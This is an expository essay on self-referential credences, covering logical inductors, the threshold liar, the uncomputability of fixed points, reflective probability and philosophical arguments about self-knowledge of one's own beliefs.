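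No efficient trader can profit by predicting which side of 0.8 the price will fall on. If the market looked more than 80% likely to set a price below 0.8, traders would buy, and if it looked less likely, they would sell. Every trader ignores differences below a certain size because its order is continuous, and the market's price is too close to 0.8 for traders to exploit the difference. The proof uses indicators of width 1/n, but it also works with a width of 2⁻ⁿ. So from some day on, the price of Lₙ on day n is within 2⁻ⁿ of 0.8. A fraction this close to 4/5 but not equal to it needs a denominator larger than 2ⁿ/5. If that day comes before day 100, any price of L₁₀₀ on day 100 that isn't exactly 0.8 has a denominator of at least 30 digits.

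Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner who asks you how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it to be below 80%.

Once the algorithm has calculated the price of Lₙ on day n, a program can check whether Lₙ is true, because the price is a fraction and can be compared exactly with 4/5. The deductive process will eventually prove the result, and the market's credence in Lₙ will then approach 1 or 0. But the market can't determine the answer on day n, because Lₙ is about the market's own credence in Lₙ on that day.

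| When | Credence in Lₙ, for large n |
|---|---|
| On day n | extremely close to 0.8 |
| Long after day n | close to 1 if the price on day n was below 0.8, close to 0 if not |

Unlike the infinitesimal differences in Christiano's construction, the differences from 0.8 here are ordinary fractions that shrink from day to day.

### Trusting later credences

An agent that can learn by thinking should usually trust what it will believe after more thought. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that Löb's theorem prevents a proof system from proving that its own proofs are trustworthy in this way. The system can prove "if this system proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove.

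A logical inductor's credence in a sentence today approaches the credence it expects to have on any later day, provided that a program can calculate the later date quickly enough. So a logical inductor that has learned how its own credences develop won't have a low credence in φ while expecting to have a high one next week.

The self-trust theorem concerns what the market would believe if it learned its later credence. For a sentence φ and a number p, let I be the continuous threshold indicator for "the later credence in φ is above p", and count φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then, with an error that shrinks to zero,

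today's expected value of (φ × I) is at least p × today's expected value of I.

If the value of I were always 0 or 1, and were 1 with reasonable probability, we could divide both sides by the expected value of I. The theorem would then mean that today's credence in φ, given that the later credence is above p, is at least p. For example, a market whose credence in φ is now low would still have a credence of at least about 0.95 in φ, conditional on its later credence being above 0.95.

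This sharp version is false, as Garrabrant and colleagues show with another liar sentence, φ, which is true exactly when the later credence in φ is below 0.5. The market's current expectation of that credence is extremely close to 0.5, and the credence is about equally likely to be below 0.5 or not. Given that the later credence will be 0.5 or more, the market's current credence in φ should be about 0. If a sharp test for "0.5 or more" replaces I, the left side is therefore about 0, because φ is false whenever the test gives 1. The right side is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the inequality fails, since it requires the left side to be at least as large as the right.

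The continuous version avoids this problem. With a threshold of 0.49 and a width of 0.01, I is close to 1 whether the later credence is slightly below 0.5 or slightly above. The left side is then about 0.5 and the right side about 0.49, so the inequality holds. With a threshold of 0.5 and the same width, I is close to 0 in both cases, and so are both sides of the inequality. The market's credence in φ is very low conditional on the later credence being exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 conditional on its being extremely close to 0.5.

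The market should not have the sharp kind of trust, because a sentence can be designed to make the later credence in it misleading. An agent that knows about the design should take it into account.

### Convergence without a useful rate

These theorems describe what happens eventually but don't give a day by which it happens. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate such a day for every provable sentence. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any error and calculate a day after which the sentence's price must stay within that error of 1 if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is provable by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof of φ. The other tries smaller and smaller errors, looking for a case where the price of φ is outside the error after the calculated day, which would show that φ is unprovable. The first search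 succeeds if φ is provable, and the second succeeds if it isn't, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence has a limit below 1. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic, so the supposed program can't exist.

This result applies to every logical inductor. It doesn't rule out a convergence rate for the introspection theorem, because the result's proof depends on sentences that may be impossible to prove or refute, whereas a program can always calculate the price on a given day. The introspection theorem guarantees that the error εₙ shrinks to zero, but it gives no rate, so εₙ might not be below 0.1 by day one million.

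The construction limits how much a trader can gain. The combined trader gains less than 1 dollar in total, and the budgets and weights ensure that, for any one member, the others together lose at most 2 dollars. So trader k with a budget of b dollars gains less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. If trader 10 has a budget of 1 dollar and makes at least 10 cents each time it bets on a certain kind of mistake, it can make fewer than 61,440 such bets. But this bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, and a trader that detects mistakes about the market's own credences may be very far down the list.

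The algorithm is also extremely slow, because every day it searches through lists of fractions for a growing number of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues call it theoretically interesting but impractical. They suggest that someone could try a small version, with a few simple traders and a standard approximation method for finding the prices, to see whether it learns logical patterns well.

Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether a logical inductor can also have accurate beliefs about the credences that the market will have in the limit. The introspection theorem doesn't answer this, because it covers prices that the program finishes calculating on a particular day, and the limiting prices are only limit-computable.

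*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. Levine's September 2026 survey still presents logical induction by its original condition, which puts no limit on how long learning can take.

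## Why self-consistent credences are hard to compute

A logical inductor can find its prices by search because they only need to be close to a fixed point. An agent whose credences must be exactly right after accounting for their own effects needs an exact fixed point. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that every continuous map from credences to credences has one, but gives no method for finding it. With only one credence, a computable map always has a computable fixed point, though no single program can find one for every map. With two or more credences that depend on each other, some computable maps have no computable fixed point.

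### One credence and a nearly flat function

Suppose a student's chance of passing an exam depends on her own credence c that she will pass. Confidence helps her within limits, and the difficulty of the paper adds a tiny correction s, which may be positive, negative or zero. Her chance f(c) is

- 1/3 + s if c is below 1/3
- c + s if c is between 1/3 and 2/3
- 2/3 + s if c is above 2/3.

If s is positive, the only fixed point is 2/3 + s. If s is negative, the only one is 1/3 + s. If s is zero, every credence from 1/3 to 2/3 is correct. So changing s from minus one millionth to plus one millionth moves the only correct credence from about 0.333 to about 0.667.

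A fixed point of f is a zero of f(c) − c. This function is positive at c = 0, negative at c = 1, and equal to s from 1/3 to 2/3. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that changes sign has a zero. *The Fan Theorem, its strong negation, and the determinacy of games* (2013) uses a function with a similar flat middle third to show that the intermediate value theorem has no constructive proof.

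To see why no program can find a fixed point, suppose s is 0 and the program must output a fraction within 1/10 of one. It can read only finitely many approximations of f before it answers, none more accurate than, say, 2⁻²⁰. If its answer is below 1/2, we change s to 2⁻²⁰. Everything the program read is still valid, so it gives the same answer, but the only fixed point is now above 2/3 and the answer is wrong by more than 1/6. If its answer is 1/2 or more, we change s to −2⁻²⁰ and the same argument applies.

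Giving the program the code for f doesn't help. For any machine M, define s as follows:

- s = 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ if M stops at step t and prints 1
- s = −2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ if M stops at step t and prints 0
- s = 0 otherwise.

A program can approximate s by running M for longer and longer. Suppose some program could turn the code for f into a fraction within 1/10 of a fixed point. If the fraction is at least 1/2, we could guess that M prints 1, and otherwise that it prints 0. This would give us a perfect guesser, meaning a program that always stops and is right about every machine that prints 0 or 1. But a programmer could build a machine that runs the guesser on the machine's own code and prints the opposite of the guess, so the guess is wrong. Therefore no perfect guesser exists, and neither does the program that approximates fixed points.

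Even so, each computable f has a computable fixed point. If f(c) − c is zero throughout some interval, that interval contains a fraction, and a program can print it. If not, every interval contains points where f(c) − c isn't zero. A program can search for such points and use the sign there to discard part of the range, much as Pauly's program did for increasing functions. One of these programs must work, but we may be unable to tell which. In *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach*, Brattka (2016) traces this result to an observation by Turing in 1937, which Specker stated in general form in 1959. According to *Effective Choice and Boundedness Principles in Computable Analysis* (2009), a single program can find a fixed point for every f where f(c) − c isn't zero throughout any interval.

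Random guessing works half the time in the exam example. The program picks 2/3 + s or 1/3 + s at random and stops without an answer if s has the wrong sign. A randomised method that never returns a wrong answer is called a Las Vegas algorithm. But *Probabilistic Computability and Choice* (2013) proves that no such algorithm can find zeros for all continuous functions that change sign. For any proposed algorithm, the proof constructs a function on which the algorithm has probability 0 of finding a zero.

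### Two credences that depend on each other

Suppose an agent has credences x and y in two statements, and each credence affects the truth of both statements. A map from the unit square to itself takes each pair (x, y) to the credences that would be warranted if the agent held x and y. V. P. Orevkov in 1963 and Günter Baigger in 1985 constructed computable maps of the square to itself that have no computable fixed point.

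It is easy to find an uncomputable map with no computable fixed point. *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (Potgieter, 2008) gives the example of a map that moves every point halfway towards some uncomputable point. It is harder to find a computable map whose fixed points are all uncomputable.

The construction starts from strings of guesses about machines. The first digit is a guess at what machine 1 prints, the second is a guess about machine 2, and so on. We call a string of length n dead if running the machines for n steps refutes one of its guesses. A program can check whether a string is dead. Some strings of every length survive, because the true outputs are never refuted. But an infinite string that is never refuted would contain no wrong guesses, so no program can print one. Stephen Kleene described a tree of strings with this property in 1952.

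If we read the strings as binary digits, each dead string covers an interval of numbers. For example, if 01 is dead, it covers the numbers from 1/4 to 1/2. These intervals cover every computable number between 0 and 1, because the digits of any computable number outside them would form a perfect guesser. But they don't cover every number between 0 and 1.

Baigger's map uses rectangles whose sides are both such intervals, so the rectangles cover every point with two computable coordinates. At each stage, points well inside the rectangles found so far move towards a target on the diagonal that no rectangle has covered yet. When a new rectangle covers the target, another target replaces it, and the direction of movement turns gradually in the newly added region. Every computable point eventually lies well inside the rectangles, so the map moves it. The targets converge to a fixed point whose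 coordinates are uncomputable.

Potgieter points out that the turning requires two dimensions. On a line, a movement to the right can change continuously into a movement to the left only by passing through zero, which creates a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem applies to Baigger's map, which is defined on the whole square, but not to Orevkov's earlier map, which was defined only at computable points and can't be extended continuously to the whole square. With a map like Baigger's, an agent could know exactly how its two credences affect the facts, and some pair of credences would be right, yet no program could approximate both numbers in any such pair.

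Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues (2012), in *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem*, measure how hard it is to find a fixed point. They treat two problems as equivalent if a program can solve either one by using a solver for the other once. In one dimension, finding a fixed point is equivalent to finding a zero of a continuous function that changes sign. In two or more dimensions, it is equivalent to finding an infinite path through an infinite binary tree. Finding self-consistent values for a thousand interdependent credences is therefore no harder, in this sense, than finding them for two. Brattka notes that a computable map always has a limit-computable fixed point.

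The problem is easy if the feedback is weak. If changing the credences by some distance changes the deserved credences by at most half that distance, the agent can start anywhere and apply the map repeatedly, and its distance from the fixed point will at least halve each time. But Brattka and colleagues prove that limiting the feedback to a factor above 1, even 1.01, doesn't make the general problem any easier.

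### Credences that are almost self-consistent

For any ε > 0, a program can find credences that the map moves by less than ε. It searches the points with rational coordinates until it confirms that the map moves one of them by less than ε. The same kind of search finds a logical inductor's prices.

Kawai's (2026) proof in *Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma* limits the search to a finite grid. If an agent has credences in three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, the credences sum to 1 and we can picture them as a point in a triangle. We divide the triangle into small triangles and label each corner with an outcome whose credence the map lowers there. Some credence must fall unless the corner is a fixed point, because the new credences also sum to 1. Sperner's lemma guarantees that some small triangle has all three labels. Each of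 the three credences falls at one of its corners, and the corners are close together, so no credence can rise by much anywhere in that triangle. Since the sum stays at 1, no credence can fall by much either.

A program can't always decide exactly whether the map lowers a credence, so Kawai first uses what is in effect an overlapping test to check how far the map moves each corner. Either some corner moves little enough to be the answer, or every corner moves far enough to be labelled reliably.

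But these credences may be far from any true fixed point. In the exam example with s equal to one millionth, a student with a credence of 1/3 has a chance of 0.333334, so her credence is almost right, yet the only true fixed point is about 0.667. *Strong Approximations and Irrationality in Financial Networks with Financial Derivatives* (2021) calls a point a weak approximation if the map moves it by less than ε, and a strong approximation if it lies within ε of a true fixed point. Our argument about the exam rules out a general method for strong approximation, even with an error of 1/10.

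A weak approximation may be good enough for a student who only wants an accurate credence, but it does not settle threshold questions. Two students with the same model of the exam could hold credences of 1/3 and 2/3, both accurate to within one millionth, and disagree about whether the right credence is above 1/2.

The difference also matters for games, and so for the reflective oracles that Fallenstein and colleagues construct from Nash equilibria. *The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2026) notes that strategies can be nearly optimal for every player without being close to an exact equilibrium. The maps in such problems are simple enough that the question is how much time a program needs. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, describes FIXP, a class that covers fixed points of maps built from basic arithmetic and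 includes Nash equilibria for three or more players. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) proves that strongly approximating equilibria between automated bidders is as hard as strongly approximating solutions to any problem in this class.

### Reflective credences without a special symbol

Christiano and colleagues' reflective agent refers to its own credences with a special symbol, P. Christiano also asked whether an agent could satisfy the weakened reflection principle for a formula that defines its credences. The agent could then refer to its credences by describing how to calculate them.

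Sam Eisenstat and a co-author construct such a formula in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*. The original existence proof works because the agent's base theory T proves nothing about the symbol P. If a formula replaces P, T might prove, for example, that the agent's credence in A is above 0.5. The agent would have to be certain of that, so it couldn't also be certain of the true interval statements about a candidate set of credences in which A gets 0.3. But the fixed-point argument has to cover every candidate.

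To avoid this, the definition starts with a search for a proof in T that refutes some finite description of the credences, such as "the credence in A is between 0.2 and 0.4". If the search finds one, the credences are defined to fit the refuted description. T could then also prove the description true by following the same search, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the search never succeeds, and T can't refute any of these descriptions.

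One way to define coherent, reflective credences is to build a complete theory of them. The construction goes through all sentences about the credences and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. The finished theory determines the credences. A program can search for a contradiction and stop if it finds one, so checking consistency means deciding whether that search ever halts. A program can guess that each search will run forever and correct the guess if the search halts, so the credences are limit-computable.

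The disadvantage is that T can prove almost nothing specific about the agent's credences. A reader of the post didn't mind this, because the agent could still learn about itself by conditioning on observations, as long as it wasn't certain of falsehoods about itself. The reader thought the more important next step was constructing an agent that assigns positive credence to its own reflection principle, which would require a weaker principle.

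No program can compute coherent credences over arithmetic, whether or not they are reflective. For any machine M, take the sentence "M prints 1". Arithmetic proves this sentence if M prints 1 and refutes it if M prints 0, so a coherent agent gives it credence 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A program that could approximate the agent's credences to within 1/4 could therefore guess M's output by checking whether its approximation is above 1/2. It would always give an answer, and the answer would be right whenever M prints 0 or 1, but no program can do this for every M.

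*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* shows that approximating coherent credences from one side is no easier than computing them. Credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1, so lower bounds that converge to the credences would be enough to compute them. The best we can get is limit-computable credences, and even these require an agent to give up a natural rule called the Gaifman condition. The rule says that the credence that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the credence that one of the first n numbers has it. In arithmetic, this forces every credence to match the truth, which isn't limit-computable because no arithmetical formula can define it. An agent that gives up the rule can be certain, for each number, that it doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction, and still give some credence to the claim that some number does.

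The paper concludes that, for limit-computable credences, "a miss here is as good as a mile", because no finite amount of computing gives a bound on the error. Many statistical methods also have guarantees only in the limit, but scientists usually know how fast those methods converge. Logical inductors avoid part of this objection, because an agent can compute and use their daily prices before the prices become coherent. However, they also lack a useful rate of convergence.

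### Learning the exact value of one's own credence

A self-modelling agent might need to compute the probability of rain given that its own credence in rain is exactly 0.7. The usual formula divides the probability it assigns to both rain and that credence by the probability it assigns to that credence alone. If the agent's uncertainty about its own credence is spread smoothly over an interval, every exact value has probability zero, and the formula gives 0/0.

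Ackerman and colleagues explain that the standard general definition of conditional probability doesn't solve this. It defines conditional probabilities only up to exceptions of total probability zero, so we could change the answer for the value 0.7 to anything we liked. Statisticians normally choose answers that vary continuously with the observed value, but such answers don't always exist. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two subroutines produced its credence. One picks a random fraction between 0 and 1, with every fraction possible, and the other picks a real number uniformly from the same range. If the agent learned the exact value, it could tell which subroutine had produced it, since the second has probability zero of picking a fraction. But every interval contains both fractions and other numbers, so no finite list of approximations is enough to identify the subroutine.

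Even when conditional probabilities can be chosen to be continuous, a program may be unable to compute them. Ackerman and colleagues prove that conditional probabilities can encode the halting problem even when they are infinitely differentiable. They also show that, for any program meant to output true facts about conditional probabilities, we can redescribe the same problem so that the program outputs nothing informative.

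If the possible credences are separate values that each have positive probability, such as the fractions a computer can store, the ordinary formula works. Another solution is to condition on a noisy reading. Let C be the agent's unknown credence, and let y be a reading of C with independent random noise, whose density p is computable and bounded. The credence in φ given y is then

E[φ × p(y − C)] / E[p(y − C)],

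where E means the expected value and φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The formula gives more weight to values of C that make the reading likely. A program can compute both averages, and it can divide them whenever the lower one is positive.

### Can a space of agents represent every response?

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant asked about a more general kind of self-reference, in which agents respond to other agents. Each agent observes another and then chooses between two actions. Its policy gives the probability that it chooses the first action for each agent it might observe. Garrabrant asked whether there is a space of agents X where similar agents have similar policies and every continuous policy belongs to some agent. This requires a continuous map from X onto [0,1]^X, the space of continuous functions from X to the numbers from 0 to 1.

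Such a space would connect the two kinds of argument used for self-reference. Write A(B) for the probability that agent A takes the first action when it observes B, and let g be any continuous map from [0,1] to itself. The policy of taking the first action with probability g(B(B)) when observing B is continuous, so some agent A has it. Then A(A) = g(A(A)), so A(A) is a fixed point of g. This is the argument of Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, which also covers the diagonal lemma behind the threshold liar. In such a space, it would prove Brouwer's theorem in one dimension.

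Garrabrant (2017), in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, also asks for a stronger property that would allow a perfectly fair agent in the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates with every opponent exactly as often as that opponent cooperates with it. An unfair agent could instead cooperate with probability 1 − p when its opponent cooperates with probability p. If the two met, both would cooperate with probability 1/2. Garrabrant notes that reflective oracles already allow a fair agent and may provide most of the other benefits.

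Eisenstat ruled out a perfect match between agents and policies, in which each policy belongs to exactly one agent and similar policies always belong to similar agents. If such a match existed, Lawvere's argument would give a fixed point that changes continuously with the map g. But in the exam example, the fixed point jumps from about 1/3 to about 2/3 as s passes through zero.

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, gives a negative answer to the original question. Lawvere's argument is constructive, so the map from agents to policies would have to contain all the information needed to find fixed points. McCallum tries to derive a contradiction from this using RCA₀, a weak system of mathematics that roughly covers what we can prove using only computable objects. However, the proof as written has a gap, because it requires a model of RCA₀ in which some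 continuous map from [0,1] to itself has no fixed point. Kawai notes that RCA₀ proves the intermediate value theorem, so no such model exists. The construction that McCallum adapts is for maps of the square, which can lack fixed points in some models of RCA₀. The negative answer may still be correct, but the one-dimensional case needs a different argument.

McCallum's answer also assumes that the space of policies has an exponential topology, a notion of closeness between policies under which an agent's response changes continuously when either its policy or the agent it observes changes. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) notes that not every topological space allows this. The result also depends on the mathematical setting. *The Countable Reals* (2024) constructs an alternative mathematical universe with a weaker logic, in which the whole numbers can serve as the agents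 and Lawvere's theorem does prove Brouwer's.

Finally, the negative answer assumes that the same notion of closeness applies to agents when they act and when others observe them. McCallum argues that a suitable space exists if agents that are close together when observed can still count as different when they act. The agents in this space are uncountably long strings of 0s and 1s, and McCallum concedes that there may be too many of them for practical use.

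## Whether rationality requires knowing one's own credences

Many philosophers hold that a forecaster is irrational if it can't tell whether its credence in rain exceeds 0.7. If they are right, the limits on what a program can compute also limit how rational it can be.

Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, states the demand for self-knowledge as two conditions:

- **Confidence.** For every statement and every number x, the agent is either certain that its credence in the statement is x or certain that it isn't.
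- **Accuracy.** If the agent is certain that its credence is x, then its credence is x.

An agent that knows only that its credence in rain lies between 0.694 and 0.710 violates Confidence, because it is neither certain that the credence is 0.7 nor certain that it isn't.

### The sure-loss argument

The usual defence of these conditions uses bets. In 1973 Soshichi Uchii argued that any agent violating either condition faces a sure loss, meaning that it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose an agent's credence in rain is 0.7, but it is only 60% confident of this. It then considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if its credence in rain is 0.7. If it sells this ticket to a bookie for 60 cents, it must pay out 1 dollar, so it loses 40 cents whether or not it rains. An agent that is wrongly certain that its credence is 0.8 would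 pay 1 dollar for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if its credence is 0.8, and would lose the whole dollar.

Roush replies that the same argument would make it irrational to be unsure about a coin that has landed out of sight. If the coin shows heads and the agent is 60% confident of heads, someone who has seen the coin can win 40 cents from the agent by buying a $1 ticket on heads for 60 cents. The agent loses because it lacks information. A sure loss has to occur in every case that the agent can't rule out, including cases where its credence in rain isn't 0.7. Theorists usually hold the agent's credences fixed when they evaluate bets, because credences determine which prices it accepts. But the price of a ticket about its credence in rain depends on its credence about that credence, so Roush holds only this second credence fixed.

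This reply is weaker for programs. Given a program's code and data, the claim that its credence in rain is above 0.7 is mathematically true or false, and a bet against a mathematical truth loses in every possible case. Roush doubts that even such bets reveal irrationality, since an agent can be unsure about mathematics too. If such bets do reveal irrationality, then rationality requires certainty about all mathematical truths, including those about one's own credences, and no program can meet that requirement.

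### Treating one's own credence as irrelevant

Another argument for Accuracy starts from a reflection principle called Self-Respect. For every statement q and every number x,

P(q | P(q) = x) = x,

where the bar means "given that". If an agent is certain that its credence in rain is 0.6, Self-Respect requires its credence in rain to be 0.6, so the principle implies Accuracy. It does not imply Confidence.

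Suppose an agent violates Self-Respect by having a credence of 0.7 in heads, given that its credence in heads is 0.5. Suppose it also thinks there is a 50% chance that its credence is 0.5. A bookie proposes three bets:

- The agent pays 70 cents for a ticket worth 1 dollar if the coin lands heads. The bookie refunds the price if the agent's credence in heads isn't 0.5.
- If the agent's credence in heads is 0.5, it sells the bookie a 1-dollar ticket on heads for 50 cents.
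- The agent pays 5 cents for a ticket worth 10 cents if its credence in heads is 0.5.

The agent loses money whatever its credence is. If the credence is 0.5, the agent loses 20 cents by buying and selling the same ticket and gains only 5 cents on the last bet. Otherwise, it loses 5 cents.

Roush points out that this requires the agent to have two different prices for heads in the same situation. An agent can avoid that without satisfying Self-Respect. Roush's alternative is a bridge principle, a rule connecting credences with credences about them, called No Gratuitous Interference:

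P(q | P(q) = x) = P(q).

The principle is that having a certain credence is no reason to have it. An agent whose credence in heads is 0.7 would keep that credence when supposing that its credence is 0.5. But if its credence really were 0.5, it would pay only 50 cents for the refundable ticket, and the bookie's scheme would fail. An agent can follow this principle and still be certain that its credence is 0.5 when it is actually 0.7.

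The principle applies only if the agent has no credence in any other statement about probabilities that is relevant to q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives an example where this condition matters. A doctor has just diagnosed an embolism when someone reminds her that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. Given that she is 90% confident in the diagnosis, she should probably be less than 90% confident. This sensible attitude violates Self-Respect, which follows from coherence and perfect self-knowledge. So an agent with perfect self-knowledge could not coherently doubt itself as the doctor does. But according to the entry, self-doubt is useful only to someone with a fairly good idea of what she believes.

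Roush also argues that uncertainty about one's own beliefs can help. On her view, a credence is a disposition to act, so a manager may be biased against women without knowing it. If he is certain that he is unbiased, he takes no precautions when hiring, whereas if he is unsure, he might remove names from applications, which has only a small downside. The table gives Roush's illustrative values for choosing a good candidate and for being right about oneself.

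| | Manager is unbiased | Manager is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of being unbiased | 4 | −3 |
| Uncertain | 1 | 3 |

With these numbers, uncertainty is better on average if the chance of bias is above one in three.

### The same offers in every case

In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein describe a sure loss that Roush's principle doesn't prevent. Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks the two are equally likely. A bookie offers her two tickets for 25 cents each. Ticket A pays 1 dollar if it rains and her credence is 0.4. Ticket B pays 1 dollar if it doesn't rain and her credence is 0.6.

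| Jane's actual credence in rain | Value of A to her | Value of B to her | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30 cents | 20 cents | buys A, which can't pay |
| 0.4 | 20 cents | 30 cents | buys B, which can't pay |

Jane loses 25 cents in every possible case. Yet she follows No Gratuitous Interference, because supposing that she has one credence or the other never changes her credence in rain. The principle ensures that no single set of bets she would accept is a guaranteed loss. But the bookie can make the same offers in every case and let her credence determine which one she accepts.

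Isaacs and Levinstein attribute the loss to a lack of self-trust. When Jane's credence in rain is 0.4, her credence in rain given that her credence is at least 0.6 is still only 0.4. An agent can trust itself without knowing its credences, so even this argument doesn't show that rationality requires full self-knowledge.

Isaacs and Levinstein propose changing how the agent makes decisions. A "self-confident" agent calculates expected utility using its credences conditional on what its credences, utilities and options actually are. They imagine a robot, Hal, whose designers can't make it certain of its own credences but can choose its decision rule. If Hal's credence in rain is 0.6, a self-confident rule makes it refuse ticket A, even if Hal thinks the ticket may well pay. Hal might be unable to explain its choice, but Isaacs and Levinstein answer that any agent that doesn't know its credences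 already lacks a full understanding of its decisions.

Hal's designers could program this rule if Hal stored its credences as exact fractions, but not in general if Hal only had approximations. A self-confident agent would pay up to 1 dollar for a ticket on "my credence is above 0.7" when this is true, and nothing when it is false. We could therefore use its bets to determine whether any of its credences is above a given threshold, which no program can do in general from approximations alone.

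### Learning one's credence by acting

An agent that doesn't know its credence may find out when it has to act. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, consider an agent with a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads. If it lands heads, the agent will become certain of heads. If it lands tails, the agent's credence will stay at 0.5, but the agent will think there is a 50% chance that it is certain of heads.

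Before the toss, a bookie buys a 1-dollar ticket on heads from the agent for 50 cents. After the toss, the agent announces its new price. If the price is 1 dollar, the coin landed heads, and the agent pays out on the ticket. If it is 50 cents, the coin landed tails, and the bookie sells the agent two worthless tickets at that price. The agent loses 50 cents either way.

However, the agent can look at the price it is about to announce. It knows that it would announce 50 cents only after tails, so it can work out how the coin landed and change its price. Zollman and Dorst conclude that if agents know they act reliably on their credences, they don't stay ignorant of those credences for long.

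An agent can remain ignorant of its exact credence if the link between its credences and actions is noisy. In one model from cognitive science, an agent acts on a few random samples instead of its exact credence. If its credence in rain is 0.6, each sample is a rainy day with probability 0.6. With ten samples, it gets exactly five rainy days about 20% of the time, while an agent with a credence of 0.5 does so about 25% of the time, so an agent that gets five rainy days learns little about which credence it has. An overlapping test can leave similar uncertainty without randomness. If the forecaster buys a ticket because its test returned "above 0.69", it can't infer from the purchase whether its credence is above 0.7.

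### Credences too close to tell apart

Timothy Williamson calls a condition luminous if an agent can know that the condition holds whenever it does. He argues that only trivial conditions are luminous. Isaacs and Levinstein apply this to credences, since nobody can reliably feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358.

Suppose that as the sky clears, an agent's credence in rain falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in steps of one billionth, which are too small for it to notice. According to Williamson, knowledge has to be reliable. Since the agent can't tell one step from the next, it can know that its credence is above 0.7 only if the credence is still above 0.7 at the next step. This condition fails at the last step above 0.7, so at that step the agent doesn't know that its credence is above 0.7.

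Isaacs and Levinstein accept that in careful judgments, a credence may simply be the number an agent arrives at when it reflects, which the agent can easily know. But they don't accept that this is true of every credence that affects a decision.

Like the continuity proof, Williamson's argument uses credences that an agent can't distinguish, but his argument requires a fixed limit on the differences the agent can detect. A program with unlimited time that can approximate its credence to any accuracy has no such limit. Having a credence above 0.7 is semidecidable and therefore luminous for the program in this idealised sense, but having a credence of exactly 0.7 is neither.

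### Three responses to the threshold liar

Let L again be the threshold liar, which is true exactly when the agent's credence in L is below 1/2. Roush's principle doesn't apply to L, because a statement about the agent's credence in L can settle whether L is true. L makes coherence incompatible with full introspection. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* proves that even the following principle leads to a contradiction in its small theory of credences: if an agent is uncertain of something, it is certain that it is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues keep coherence and weaken introspection.

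Michael Caie argued in 2013 that sentences like L count against coherence instead. One common argument for coherence is that it makes credences more accurate. Caie thinks that an agent should measure accuracy only in the worlds that could be actual if it adopted the credences in question. Let x be its credence in L and y its credence in the negation, and measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth:

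- If x is 1/2 or more, L is false, and the total inaccuracy is x² + (1 − y)².
- If x is below 1/2, L is true, and the total inaccuracy is (1 − x)² + y².

The lowest possible total is 1/4, when x = 1/2 and y = 1. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.5. The best coherent choice is a credence of 1/2 in both, with a total of 1/2.

Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's approach can also require negative credences and different credences in logically equivalent sentences. It can also require failures of introspection, which is a problem for anyone who gave up coherence to keep introspection. She suggests that an agent should instead judge possible credences by how accurate they seem given its current ones. If inaccuracy is measured by squared distance, any coherent credence in L looks best to an agent that already has it, so this test doesn't tell the agent which one to adopt.

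Caie changes the betting argument in the same way, and here Campbell-Moore recommends that agents not bet according to their credences. For example, whatever price the agent sets for a 1-dollar ticket on L, a bookie can win at least 50 cents, just as a trader with a sharp threshold could against any market.

Campbell-Moore's own theory, presented in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability. A Kripkean Proposal* (2015), gives some sentences only a range of probabilities. It adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which classifies sentences as true or false in stages. Her theory classifies a sentence about truth or probability only when earlier stages settle it. It never classifies L, because settling L would require information about L's probability, which depends on L. The theory implies only that this probability is between 0 and 1, inclusive.

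She restates introspection to say that if it is *true* that P(φ) ≥ a, then P("P(φ) ≥ a") = 1. In her theory, neither "P(L) ≥ 1/2" nor its negation is true, so the principle does not apply and there is no contradiction. However, some laws of probability cannot hold in this theory. In one version, "this liar sentence is true or it isn't" no longer has probability 1.

Campbell-Moore also develops a theory that keeps ordinary probability but in which probabilities are repeatedly revised in stages. In one variant, the probability of a sentence is the proportion of earlier stages at which it was true. If L starts with probability 0, it is true at that stage, so its next probability is 1, which makes it false. Its probability then becomes 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. It is hard to say which stage, if any, gives the correct interpretation.

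Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgment about the liar sentence L. Bowen treats this as a definite attitude and models it as an imprecise credence, which is a set of numbers instead of a single one. If an agent's credence in L is the whole range from 0 to 1, it is neither clearly below 1/2 nor clearly 1/2 or more, so the agent has no reason to become certain of L or its negation.

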